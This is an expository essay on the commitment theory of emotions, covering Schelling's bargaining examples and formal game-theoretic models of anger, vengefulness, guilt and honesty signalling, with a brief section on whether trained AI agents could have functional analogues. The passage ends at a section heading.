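# Emotions as commitment devices in strategic interaction, and their analogues in trained agents

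## The commitment problem and the idea that emotions solve it

According to the commitment theory of emotions, anger, vengefulness, guilt and love exist partly because they make people carry out threats and promises that they would later drop if they acted on calculation alone. Economists developed the theory from the study of bargaining, and biologists, psychologists and philosophers have since adopted and disputed it. A threat or promise changes what other people do only if they believe it, and they have reason to doubt it if carrying it out would leave the person who made it worse off. This commitment problem arises for any agent that bargains with others, including computer programs that play games and negotiate.

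In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) illustrates the problem with a threat and a promise. In the first example, a driver threatens to bump any car that does not yield to him. If another driver pulls out anyway, the threat has already failed, and a collision would damage both cars and gain the first driver nothing. If he weighs the consequences, he will brake. In the second, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, who would gladly swear never to inform on him. But once free, the prisoner would have every reason to go to the police. The kidnapper foresees this and keeps him, although both men would prefer release followed by silence.

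The driver and the prisoner both face a commitment problem: each would gain if the other side believed him, but would lose by doing what he said when the time came. A threat that works never has to be carried out, which is why, as Schelling observed, the more certain the punishment is, the less likely anyone is to suffer it. But someone whose promise works still has to keep it, and takes the loss every time.

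Game theorists describe this difficulty using subgame-perfect equilibrium. A game with several moves contains smaller games, called subgames, that begin at later points in play. A set of strategies is subgame-perfect if in every subgame, including those that play never reaches, each player does as well as possible given what the others do. One finds such an equilibrium by working backwards from the last move, determining what each player would do in anticipation of the moves that follow. The driver's last choice is between collision and braking, and he brakes. The other driver foresees this and pulls out. In equilibrium, every threat and promise must be worth carrying out if the moment comes, which rules out both the driver's threat and the prisoner's oath. Del Corral (2015), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, describes the resulting puzzle. If keeping one's word is in one's interest,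 the commitment was unnecessary, and if it is not, keeping it looks irrational. Yet people make such promises, believe them and keep them.

### Three games

Most research on the subject uses three small games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and a second player accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, analyze a version with 4 euros and offers in whole euros. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer of 1 euro or more, so in equilibrium the proposer keeps 3 euros or all 4. But if he knew that she would refuse anything below 2 euros, he would do best to split the money equally.

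In the trust game, one player can send money to a second player, the trustee, and the sum grows when it is sent. The trustee then decides how much to send back, if anything. Suppose the first player has 3 euros, which double to 6 if he sends them. A selfish trustee would keep all 6, so the first player sends nothing and ends with 3, while the trustee ends with 0. If the trustee could bind herself to return 4, the first player would send the money and end with 4, and she would end with 2.

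In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the repeated version, each player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. If another round is likely enough, a selfish player may cooperate to keep the other cooperating.

The ultimatum and trust games also show that commitment is not inherently tied to kindness. Commitment leaves both players richer in the trust game, but in the ultimatum game it wins one player a bigger share of a fixed sum, and any refusal destroys the whole sum. Akdeniz and van Veelen see this as a strength of the theory, because the same mechanism would explain both honesty and the taste for revenge.

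### Gaining by giving up choices

Schelling's answer to the commitment problem was that an agent can gain by removing some of its own options. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. His claim is now true, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

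The essay became the second chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory, and not the book itself.

Schelling listed the tactic's weaknesses. The other side must see and understand the commitment. The commitment must also be hard to undo, because the seller in the example could look for the third party and offer him a little money to cancel the bet. If both sides commit themselves to incompatible demands, they reach a deadlock. People also have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, as they would in an imaginary society where "cross my heart" was absolutely binding. The kidnapper's prisoner, for example, might have to commit a crime in front of his captor, so that each man knew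 of a crime the other had committed.

The essay mentions emotion only in passing. Schelling remarks that a man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. He adds that someone who wants to make a costly threat believable might pretend to want revenge enough to accept the damage to himself, "but this option is probably most readily available to the truly revengeful." Most of the later theory is already in that remark. A vengeful person doesn't need a bet or a third party to make his threat believable, because he would actually prefer to carry it out.

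### From bargaining to the emotions

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed the theory of reciprocal altruism, which holds that natural selection can favour helping unrelated individuals, even at an immediate loss to the helper, if they are likely to return the help. He suggested that friendship, gratitude, sympathy, guilt and moralistic aggression (anger at those who take without giving back) regulate this exchange in people. In his account, these emotions benefit the people who have them through later exchanges, so they need not commit anyone to an act that will never benefit them.

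That further step came in the 1980s. The economist Jack Hirshleifer stated the idea in the title of his 1987 paper, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. In the same year, the economist Robert Frank built a model in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function...* in which people's tastes depend on how well those tastes solve commitment problems. His example was blushing. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but being known as someone who blushes when lying can be a great advantage where trust matters. Frank extended the argument to love, sympathy, jealousy and rage in *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

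Part of Frank's argument is that emotions can correct for impatience. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains that people give too much weight to immediate consequences, so they are tempted to cheat even when honesty would benefit them more in the long run. Guilt counters the temptation by making cheating feel bad right away. Evolution works by modifying what already exists, and a feeling that restrains impatience in particular situations may have been easier to produce than better foresight. This history is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened. The argument also means that Frank's theory covers both emotions that serve the agent's own long-run interest by correcting for impatience and emotions that do not serve it, such as one that drives him to revenge in a last encounter.

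In 2001 the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse brought together Schelling, Hirshleifer and Frank with anthropologists, lawyers and animal behaviour researchers in *Evolution and the Capacity for Commitment*, which asked whether natural selection had shaped the capacity to make, judge and keep commitments. The idea's influence since then has been uneven. Akdeniz and van Veelen find it missing from almost all overviews of how cooperation evolved, which usually rely on repeated interaction, interaction among relatives or neighbours and, to a lesser extent, partner choice. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (2017), Reed and DeScioli, who have run some of the experiments themselves, say that psychologists were also slow to test the idea.

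### Which emotion for which problem

Anger can help someone resist a bad bargain. Reed and DeScioli describe a seller who flies into a rage at a low offer for a house and storms out. A calm seller would accept a poor price rather than lose the sale, so a buyer who knows this can keep the offer low. Anger may make the seller prefer no sale to a poor price, and a buyer who can see this does better to offer more.

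Vengefulness similarly helps deter harm, though it acts after the harm is done, sometimes long after. Once someone has been robbed or cheated, punishing the culprit takes effort, carries risk and does not undo the loss. A would-be thief who expects the victim to weigh this calmly can therefore go ahead, but one who expects the victim to pursue him no matter what has reason to leave that victim alone. It helps to distinguish vengefulness from anger, though writers on the subject often treat them as one thing, because anger over an offer can pass in minutes, while a threat of revenge is useful only if the desire for revenge lasts.

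Guilt can make promises credible. The trustee with 6 euros gains by keeping them all, but if doing so would make her feel guilty enough, she prefers to send some back. A first player who knows this about her can safely hand the money over.

Love can support a much longer-term promise. Two people who set up a household give up other opportunities and invest in children or property that they cannot easily take elsewhere. Either may later meet someone who suits them better. If each stayed only as long as the other was the best match available, both would be wise to limit their investment from the start. The investment is safer if each is attached to the other in particular and would remain so after meeting a better match. Formal models of threats and promises give more exact conditions under which each of these dispositions would benefit the person who has it.

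### Feelings, contracts and reputation

People can also make their commitments credible by signing contracts, posting bonds or having a reputation to protect. In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, the anthropologist Daniel Fessler and the philosopher Katinka Quintelier sort commitments by where the penalty for backing out comes from. In subjective commitment, the agent values the course of action for itself, and the penalties for abandoning it are internal, mainly unpleasant feelings. In objective commitment, the agent has done something that attaches external penalties to changing course or removes the alternatives. Someone who merely resolves to save for retirement can change his mind for free, but not after he has put the money into an account with heavy penalties for early withdrawal.

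Researchers disagree about how to classify reputation. Nesse groups it with the emotions, as a source of commitment that no contract enforces. Fessler and Quintelier place it outside the agent, because a person who keeps a promise only for others' praise is no more attached to the promise than a hired worker is to the job. Their division is more useful for identifying what drives behaviour. Under it, a commitment is emotional when a feeling or disposition inside the agent secures it without help from a contract, a penalty or future rewards.

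Fessler and Quintelier also object to calling emotions "commitment devices". They define a device as an action someone takes to make a commitment binding, and they argue that applying the term to an emotion splits the person into a strategist and an emotional self that the strategist uses. Frank's wider usage has nonetheless caught on. In his usage, a commitment device is anything that makes an agent carry out a threat or promise it would otherwise abandon, whether or not anyone chose the device.

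Their more serious objection is that observers lack reliable evidence of commitment, since feelings change and people can lie about them. Frank replied that a false front is hard and tiring to keep up, so long acquaintance reveals character. Fessler and Quintelier answer that spies keep one up when the reward is large enough, and that years of honest conduct give a calculating person no reason to stay honest once a big opportunity arrives. Collins has a similar worry about psychopaths who seem trustworthy. This is a strong objection to the claim that observers can read character reliably when the stakes are high, but it doesn't challenge the claim that guilt or anger binds those who really feel it. Akdeniz and van Veelen grant that someone who only seemed committed would have an advantage, but propose studying how people behave first and then asking how evolution made credible commitment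 possible.

In ordinary life, the different kinds of commitment occur together. An angry man who makes threats in front of a crowd will lose face if he backs down, so his temper has created an external penalty for doing so. Fessler and Quintelier think that creating such penalties is much of anger's function. They suggest that romantic love works similarly, since it leads people to turn other suitors away and so leaves them with fewer alternatives.

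Repeated play is the main obstacle to identifying emotional commitment from behaviour. A player who punishes a defector in round three of ten may be angry, or may be trying to secure better treatment in later rounds. Unprofitable retaliation is more informative, because it leaves the agent worse off and can bring no later gain, as in a last round or when nobody will know of it. Even then, people may retaliate because true one-off encounters were so rare in the human past that people never evolved to treat them differently. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt this, since participants in experiments distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and games that are not.

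### Trained agents and the marks of emotional commitment

Reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents now face commitment problems too. A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions and comes to repeat those that brought more reward, so it could learn to retaliate habitually if doing so increased its total reward over training, even if a particular act of retaliation reduced it. A language-model agent uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, to choose actions in a game or task, usually with instructions and a written memory. The model has learned from many human descriptions of anger and remorse, and it can write a furious message without any lasting disposition to act angrily. The question for both kinds of agent is whether they have a functional equivalent of an emotion, meaning a state that plays the same causal role, whatever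 it is made of and whether or not it is felt.

Five features would mark emotional commitment in a person or a program:

- A typical trigger. Anger follows an insult or an unfair offer, and an agent that punishes everybody alike is doing something else.
- Action against immediate interest, with unprofitable retaliation as the clearest case.
- Persistence against recalculation. The agent goes through with the act even when it has had the chance to work out that backing down would pay better.
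- Observability, or how likely others are to recognise the disposition before they decide how to treat the agent. A secret readiness for revenge deters nobody.
- An effect on others that makes the disposition pay on average. A responder who refuses low offers loses money at each refusal, and has to earn it back through the better offers that people make once they know what she is like.

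## Formal models of anger and credible threats

A disposition to refuse unfair offers can spread only if people who have it end up, on average, with more than people who lack it. Biologists measure this advantage in offspring and economists usually in money, but the calculation is the same. In the ultimatum game, whether the disposition gives responders an advantage depends mostly on what proposers know about them.

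### A worked example

Suppose a proposer and a responder have 10 euros to divide, and proposers usually offer 1. Most responders accept, because 1 is better than nothing. A committed responder refuses anything below 4. A proposer who recognises that she is committed does best to offer 4 and keep 6, since a lower offer would leave him with nothing.

Let p be the probability that a proposer recognises the committed responder before making his offer. If he does, she earns 4. If he doesn't, he offers 1, she refuses, and she earns nothing. Her average is therefore 4p, while an uncommitted responder gets 1 every time. Commitment earns her more on average when p > 1/4, which can be true even if she refuses and earns nothing in most of her encounters.

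More generally, p has to exceed the usual offer divided by the demand. If the usual offer were 3, a demand of 4 would be worthwhile only if p were above 3/4, so commitment is easiest to establish where responders are usually offered the least.

Now suppose that proposers cannot tell committed responders from uncommitted ones and know only the share f who are committed. All responders accept an offer of 4, which leaves the proposer with 6. Only uncommitted responders accept an offer of 1, so that offer earns the proposer 9 with probability 1 − f. He therefore offers 4 when 6 > 9(1 − f), which means f > 1/3.

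Above that share, uncommitted responders also get 4, so commitment gives no advantage. If a few proposers still offer 1 by mistake, committed responders do slightly worse because they refuse it. Below a third, proposers offer 1 and committed responders earn nothing. Proposers' knowledge of the share alone therefore cannot start the spread of commitment, and does not help maintain it once it has spread.

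This changes if proposers know f and also recognise each responder's type, committed or uncommitted, with probability p. Once f is above a third, they offer 4 to responders whose type they don't recognise and 1 to those they recognise as uncommitted. Committed responders always get 4, while uncommitted ones average 4 − 3p, which is less for any p above zero. Commitment needs p > 1/4 to spread when it is rare, but much weaker recognition can sustain it once it is common.

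All of this assumes that the proposer cannot choose another responder. If he could take his 10 euros to somebody who would accept 1, the committed responder would be worse off for being recognised as committed. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that partner choice works against people who refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, although it favours honest trustees in the trust game.

### Commitment without kinship or repetition

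In the worked example, the proposer raises his offer purely out of self-interest. As Akdeniz and van Veelen argue, the responder gains because her disposition changes what he does before she has to act. The example does not rely on kinship or repeated interaction, the usual explanations of how cooperation evolved.

The responder does need a proposer who can imagine how she will react. Akdeniz and van Veelen think this may help explain why humans differ from other apes. Kinship and repetition alone would not predict the difference, because members of human hunter-gatherer groups are about as closely related as members of chimpanzee or gorilla groups, and human interactions are no more repeated.

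Akdeniz and van Veelen's theory makes different predictions for the ultimatum game depending on whether responders can commit to refusing low offers and whether proposers can detect that commitment. Without commitment, selection removes refusals, and offers fall to the smallest positive amount or to zero. If responders can commit and proposers can always see it, proposers offer whatever a responder demands. Selection then favours ever higher demands, and in the worked example a responder who insisted on 9 would do best. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect a continuing struggle, with outcomes somewhere between these extremes, because people who only pretend to be committed would make everyone's commitment harder to believe.

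The models also predict that willingness to refuse an offer should depend on what else the proposer could have offered. A commitment to refuse bad offers achieves little when the proposer had no better one to make. A fixed dislike of inequality would not depend on the proposer's alternatives.

Commitment can spread even when it makes people poorer overall. Suppose proposers in the worked example recognise committed responders half the time. A committed responder then averages 2 while an uncommitted one gets 1, so the committed type spreads. But half of her encounters end with nothing for either player, so she and her proposers together average 5 instead of 10. The proposers' losses don't affect the spread, because selection among responders depends only on the responders' own payoffs.

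Akdeniz and van Veelen give the example of a mafia boss who destroys businesses that won't pay for protection. Such extortion reduces total wealth and often moves money from poorer people to richer ones, but victims hand over more to someone known to carry out these threats.

### Refusals as mistakes

A rival explanation is that refusals are mistakes that selection is slow to remove. A responder who refuses 1 euro out of 10 loses only 1 euro, but a proposer who offers 1 euro to someone who would have accepted 2 loses the 8 he would have kept. Proposers may therefore evolve to make higher offers to avoid refusal, and as offers rise, responders come under less pressure to lower their demands. Gale and colleagues in 1995 and Rand and colleagues in 2013 built models in which this difference in losses, together with a steady supply of mutations, keeps offers above the minimum.

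In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) rebuilt both models and found that the results came mostly from the way mutation worked. A mutant's demand was a random amount between nothing and the whole sum, so it averaged half the sum whatever its parent had demanded. Selection pushed demands towards zero, but mutation kept raising them. When mutants could differ from their parents by at most a tenth of the sum, offers and demands were much lower.

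*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2023) identifies a further problem with any model in which refusing brings only costs. In such a model, the most common minimum acceptable offer should be zero, and higher minimums should become steadily rarer. But in pooled data from eight experiments, more participants set their minimum between a quarter and half of the sum than set it below a quarter. This is strong evidence against explaining refusals as mere mistakes, but only indirect evidence for commitment. The paper accordingly concludes only that the data do not rule out explanations based on commitment.

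The paper also includes a simulation of commitment, adapted from a 2000 model by Nowak and colleagues. Each individual inherits the smallest offer it will accept (its demand), the offer it makes when it can't see a responder's demand, and the most it will offer to match a demand it can see. Proposers see the responder's demand with a fixed probability. When they never see it, demands stay low. As the probability rises, demands rise too. Over most of the range, proposers also offer more to responders whose demands they can't see, because refusal has become common enough to be worth allowing for. The share f has the same effect in the worked example.

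Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge that fixing this probability in advance is artificial. Responders would want to reveal high demands and hide low ones, so visibility would itself evolve. The simulation shows that partial visibility is enough for commitment to spread, but it does not explain how people came to be partly visible.

### Selection acting on preferences

The responders in these models inherit a demand and follow it as a rule. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari introduced in 1992, they inherit preferences instead. Two people play a game, and each chooses whatever best satisfies their own preferences, given what the other is likely to do. Preferences that lead to better material results, such as more money or offspring, become more common. A preference for something other than money can therefore spread if the people who have it earn more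 money.

Suppose, for example, that a responder would feel insulted if she accepted less than 4 euros, and that it would take 3.50 euros to make up for the insult. Accepting an offer of 3 euros is then worth 3 − 3.50 = −0.50 to her, so she refuses. Her refusal is rational given what she wants, and no contract or plan forces it on her, which makes her the truly revengeful person in Schelling's remark.

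Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the method to people who punish those who harm them, even when it is too late to prevent the damage. He showed that people with such incentives can have greater reproductive success. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, considered a population that plays both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. They assumed that each person has the same social preferences in both games. A strong preference for reciprocity evolved, with little interest in equality as such. This preference is closer to anger than to a general sense of fairness, because it depends on how somebody has treated you.

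The results change when nobody can observe other people's preferences, because proposers then treat vengeful and calm responders alike. A taste for revenge can then affect a responder's earnings only through her own actions. Ely and Yilankaya (1997) proved in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* that evolution must in this case lead to a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs measured in fitness, meaning that nobody could get a better material result by changing only their own behaviour.

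This condition does not quite eliminate empty threats. If every proposer offers 4 and every responder would refuse anything lower, responders lose nothing by being ready to refuse, because no one offers less. But Ely and Yilankaya showed that, under weak further assumptions, play must be a perfect equilibrium, meaning one that survives occasional mistakes by other players. If a few proposers offer 1 by accident, vengeful responders refuse and calm ones take the money. The calm type gains slightly each time, so the threat eventually disappears.

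In 2007 Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya examined cases between full observability of preferences and none. They too found that selection favours materially self-interested play when preferences are private, but also that a small chance of observing an opponent's preferences perfectly can upset some otherwise stable outcomes, even strict Nash equilibria, in which anyone who changed strategy alone would do worse. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that an almost uninformative signal of those preferences does not have this effect, however often people receive it. If the same holds for anger, an unmistakable outburst that others see occasionally could influence their behaviour more than a constant but barely readable scowl.

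Observability may not be necessary in small groups. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, proved that a preference for punishing unfair offers can succeed among anonymous players if they interact in small groups. The worked example suggests one reason. When a responder refuses an offer of 1, she loses 1 and the proposer loses 9. In a group of fewer than ten people, the proposer's loss lowers the average payoff of the other members by more than 1, so the responder gains relative to their average. In a large population, this effect vanishes.

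*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, raises the more general objection that models of this kind usually assume agents always play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences, which artificially restricts the strategies they can use. In the worked example, a proposer who cares only about money has to give in once he recognises a committed responder. The model leaves out proposers with the same preferences who follow a rule of never offering more than 1. If such proposers were common, a committed responder would gain nothing from being recognised.

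### Frustration and anger

A fixed taste for refusing says little about what sets anger off. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, derive it from disappointed expectations. Their measure of frustration is:

frustration = payoff expected at the start − best payoff still available

If the result is negative, frustration is zero. A setback frustrates a player only if he can no longer get what he expected.

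Frustration then makes the player value harm to the person he blames. He chooses the action with the highest value of:

own payoff − θ × blame × other player's payoff

Here θ measures how prone a player is to anger, and blame can never exceed frustration. When θ or blame is zero, the player cares only about his own money. As either grows, he will give up more of his own money to reduce the other player's.

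The main example is a reduced ultimatum game. Ann can make a fair offer, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or a greedy one, which gives her 3 and Bob 1 if he accepts and both of them nothing if he refuses. Suppose Bob was sure Ann would make the fair offer, but she makes the greedy one. He expected 2 and can now get at most 1, so his frustration is 1. If he blames her for all of it, accepting is worth 1 − 3θ to him, where θ is his sensitivity to anger, and refusing is worth 0. He therefore refuses if θ is greater than 1/3. If Ann knows that it is, she makes the fair offer.

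But if Bob expected the greedy offer all along, he feels no frustration and accepts it, however hot-tempered he is. Ann foresees this and makes the greedy offer. Both outcomes are equilibria, so a bad temper doesn't guarantee Bob good treatment unless he also expects it. The model therefore predicts that people who have learned to expect little will feel little anger at greedy offers and so do little to deter them.

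In the 10-euro example, the formula shows that slightly unfair offers are the hardest to deter. Suppose a responder expects 4. An offer of 1 leaves her 3 short and would give the proposer 9, so she refuses if 27θ > 1, or θ > 1/27. An offer of 3 leaves her 1 short and would give the proposer 7, so she refuses only if 7θ > 3, or θ > 3/7, which is more than eleven times as high. A responder whose θ lies between these two values refuses 1 but accepts 3, so a proposer can still safely offer her slightly less than she expects.

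The model has three versions, which differ in whom the frustrated player blames. With simple anger, he turns on whoever is present, as when a handyman hits his thumb with a hammer and takes it out on his apprentice. In the second version, he blames people only if they could have left him better off by acting differently. In the third, he blames them only for what they intended, and the threat in the reduced ultimatum game fails. If Bob is certain that Ann meant to be fair, he treats a greedy offer as a slip, does not blame her and accepts it. Anger would therefore be a weaker deterrent in someone who trusted other people's good intentions unconditionally.

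Battigalli and colleagues prove that when a leader moves once and a single follower responds, an angry follower earns at least as much money on average, in every equilibrium, as one who cares only about money. They also prove that if the follower has a threat that would improve his position, and θ is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which the threat works and he earns strictly more, at least in the two versions that don't depend on intentions. If he has no such threat and neither player randomises, anger has no effect. This is the case in the trust game, where anger gives the trustee no reason to send money back.

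In the equilibria where neither player randomises, anger never breaks out because the leader avoids provoking it, so the most successful tempers are hard to observe. There are also equilibria in which both players randomise and Bob sometimes refuses. With θ = 1, for example, Ann makes the greedy offer half the time and Bob refuses a third of those offers. If θ were higher, she would make greedy offers more often, because Bob stays calm enough to accept some of them only if he expects little. In these equilibria, a hotter temper earns him less, though never less than the 1 he would get if he cared only about money.

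These results assume that the leader knows how prone to anger the follower is. Battigalli and colleagues defend this assumption for people who know each other well or meet face to face. They see their results as support for the theory that anger evolved to win better treatment in conflicts of interest. But their model doesn't explain how the leader learns the follower's temper, and the work on unobservable preferences shows how much depends on the leader knowing it.

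The follower's gain can also come at a bystander's expense. In one of their examples, Ann chooses between two projects, each of which one of two followers can veto. The first would pay Ann 7, Bob 1 and Darryl 3, and Bob can veto it. The second would pay Ann 6, Bob 2 and Darryl 2, and Darryl can veto it. A veto leaves all three with nothing. If everyone cares only about money, Ann picks the first. If Bob would be angry enough to veto it, she may pick the second. Bob then gains 1 and Ann and Darryl lose 1 each, without anyone actually getting angry.

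### When both sides are committed

In this model, only the follower can be angry when making a choice, because nothing has happened to frustrate the leader before the leader moves. In many real disputes either side may be committed, and as Schelling warned, incompatible commitments end in deadlock. If a proposer will never offer more than 3 euros and a responder will never accept less than 4, they lose the full 10 euros over a difference of 1. Either commitment might have been profitable against a more flexible partner.

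A version of the hawk-dove game, a standard biological model of conflict, shows how far such commitments can spread. Suppose pairs of people claim shares of 10 euros. Flexible people split the money equally with each other, but give in to anyone who insists on 7. Two people who both insist get nothing. If a share h of the population insists, an insister earns 7(1 − h) on average, and a flexible person earns 3h + 5(1 − h), or 5 − 2h. Insisters earn more as long as h is below 2/5, so their share grows to that level, where they meet each other often enough to lose their advantage. At that point, 16% of meetings end with nothing for anyone, and everybody averages 4.20 euros, compared with 5 in an entirely flexible population.

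In *On Playing with Emotion*, Charcon and Monteiro (2024) simulated a related problem with 2,500 agents on a grid, each bargaining with its four neighbours. Each agent followed one of five strategies named after emotions. "Angry" agents offered 20% of the sum at stake and accepted nothing under 50%, so two of them could never agree. When a deal failed, both agents lost a life, and an agent that ran out of lives was replaced by a new one with the most common strategy among its neighbours. In one run, angry agents fell from about a fifth of the population to 1.2%, yet they held an average of 208 dollars each, about twice what every agent had started with.

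The simulation shows that a hard bargainer can grow rich while its type nearly dies out, if failed deals are dangerous enough. When Charcon and Monteiro gave agents more lives, angry ones became more common. These are not findings about anger itself, because the researchers chose the percentages that define each emotion, and the agents' emotions never changed in response to anything. Some of the angry agents' wealth may also reflect the rule that a proposer keeps the money when a deal fails.

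Vengefulness can ruin two people gradually. Suppose each act of revenge lowers the avenger's payoff by 1 and the victim's by 3, and both people always avenge an injury. A single accidental injury then starts a series of reprisals that neither will end, and each reprisal lowers their combined payoff by 4. If one of them were not vengeful, the series would end after at most one reprisal. Vengeful people therefore do best among people who are not vengeful, whom they meet less often as vengefulness spreads.

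## Formal models of guilt, love and credible promises

Honest people, unlike vengeful ones, do best when they deal with others like themselves. Two honest partners earn more than two cheats do, but a cheat with an honest partner earns the most. Whether honesty can spread therefore depends on who deals with whom.

### Paying to find an honest partner

In *Passions within Reason*, Frank (1988) models cheating in a joint venture as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 6 while the cooperator earns 0. Let h be the share of cooperators in the population.

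If nobody can tell the types apart, people pair up at random. When a share h of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 4h and a defector 6h + 2(1 − h), or 2 + 4h. Defectors always earn 2 more, so cooperators die out. If everyone could see everyone else's type for free, cooperators would pair only with each other and earn 4, leaving defectors to pair with each other and earn 2. Defectors would then die out.

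Now suppose a cooperator can pay 1 to find out who the other cooperators are. If she pays, she earns 4 − 1 = 3. If she doesn't and is paired with a random partner, she earns 4h on average. She stops checking when 4h > 3, or h > 3/4.

Below that share, cooperators check and earn 3 while defectors earn 2, so cooperators become more common. Above it, cooperators stop checking, so defectors can exploit them again. Defectors then average at least 5 and cooperators at most 4, so cooperators become less common. The population settles near 75% cooperators.

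*Explaining Tastes*, a chapter in the teaching manual for Frank's economics textbook, uses the same model with payoffs of 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, and 8 and 0 when only one side defects. Cooperators pay 1 for goggles that reveal each person's type, and their share of the population settles at 5/6. In both examples, the cooperators' share is 1 − (cost of checking ÷ payoff from mutual cooperation), so a lower checking cost leaves fewer defectors. But if checking cost more than 2 in the first example, cooperators who checked would earn less than defectors, and cooperation would collapse.

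The goggles make it easy for cooperation to start, because one payment reveals every cooperator, however few there are. If each inspection of a possible partner instead costs 0.5, a cooperator earns 4 − 0.5/h, because she inspects 1/h people on average to find another cooperator. This is more than a defector's 2 only if h is above 1/4. Above that threshold, cooperators could grow to about 85% of the population, but a handful of them could never reach it, so the model explains how honesty lasts better than how it began.

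Imperfect detection must also be fairly accurate for cooperators to earn more than defectors. If cooperators have a cooperative partner with probability x and defectors with probability y, cooperators average 4x and defectors 2 + 4y. Cooperators therefore earn more only if x − y > 1/2, which means their chance of having a cooperative partner must be more than 50 percentage points higher than defectors' chance.

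Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher made a related objection in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005). In experiments, people who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance. Yet selfish players earned more than those who cooperated conditionally, which suggests that selection would favour the selfish. Frank (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, denied that his theory had been refuted. But he also restated his standard that economists should add a taste to their models only if they can plausibly show that it does not hold people back in competition for resources, and predicting choices better than chance is not enough to show that.

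### Why fakers do not destroy the signal

If looking honest raises a player's payoff, cheating while looking honest raises it more. Suppose that fakers are indistinguishable from cooperators and make up a share f of the people who look cooperative. A cooperator who checks then averages 4(1 − f) − 1, or 3 − 4f. A faker averages 6(1 − f) + 2f, or 6 − 4f, which is always 3 more. Unless keeping up the act lowers a faker's payoff by at least 3, fakers multiply until looking honest is no longer evidence of cooperation.

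Frank replies with an analogy to butterflies. Predators avoid the monarch because it tastes foul, and they also avoid the viceroy, which has similar markings but, in Frank's account, does not use resources to produce the taste. If viceroys could copy the markings perfectly, immediately and without using resources, they would outnumber monarchs, and predators would stop avoiding either. Frank infers that where an imitation and the real thing have coexisted for a long time, copying must be slow or require resources. He argues likewise that if the outward signs of emotion were worthless, people would have stopped relying on them long ago.

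Frank expects people who have the relevant emotions to coexist uneasily with people who fake them. If nobody cheated, nobody would bother to check, and the first cheat would succeed easily. His example of a successful liar is Hitler, who convinced Neville Chamberlain in 1938 that he would keep his word. He thinks fakers are restrained somewhat because others despise them and warn their friends.

The inference from butterflies is weaker when applied to people. A biologist can test whether monarchs taste bad, but the theory's critics doubt that an honest face reliably indicates honest conduct. People might keep trusting faces because they have no better evidence. Frank also asks his readers to imagine losing an envelope containing $1,000 and to name someone, not a relative or spouse, who would certainly return it. Most people can name somebody, though they would have had no way of knowing if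 that person had ever kept such an envelope. He acknowledges that this shows only that they believe they can judge character.

Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, traces the difficulty to the types of people Frank's 1987 model leaves out. People can be honest or dishonest and can look like either, which makes four types, but the model includes only honest people who look honest and dishonest people who look dishonest. If dishonest people who look honest are added, they drive out cooperation. Biologists call this the green-beard problem, after Richard Dawkins's imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. A mutant with the beard but not the kindness would do better than both the gene's carriers and those without it.

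Koliofotis uses Frank's own ideas to propose a partial answer to the problem of faking. If an emotion such as guilt causes both the honest behaviour and the blush, a mutation that removes the behaviour by removing the guilt also removes the blush. However, a different mutation could still produce the expression in some other way, and a person could still learn to act. The argument also requires particular emotions to have their own recognisable signs, and Koliofotis notes that researchers have yet to establish which of them do. An emotion can have many expressions, and other emotions can share them.

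The balance could also shift as detection and deception both improve. Frank argued that people will scrutinise each other more when cheats do more damage. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that, by the same reasoning, cheats will put more effort into deception when they gain more from it. In the first example, a cooperator who mistakes a faker for a cooperator gets 0 instead of 4, and the faker gets 6 instead of 2. Each side has 4 at stake, so neither has the stronger incentive to improve, and the payoffs alone do not predict who would win.

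### Can anyone rationally cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma?

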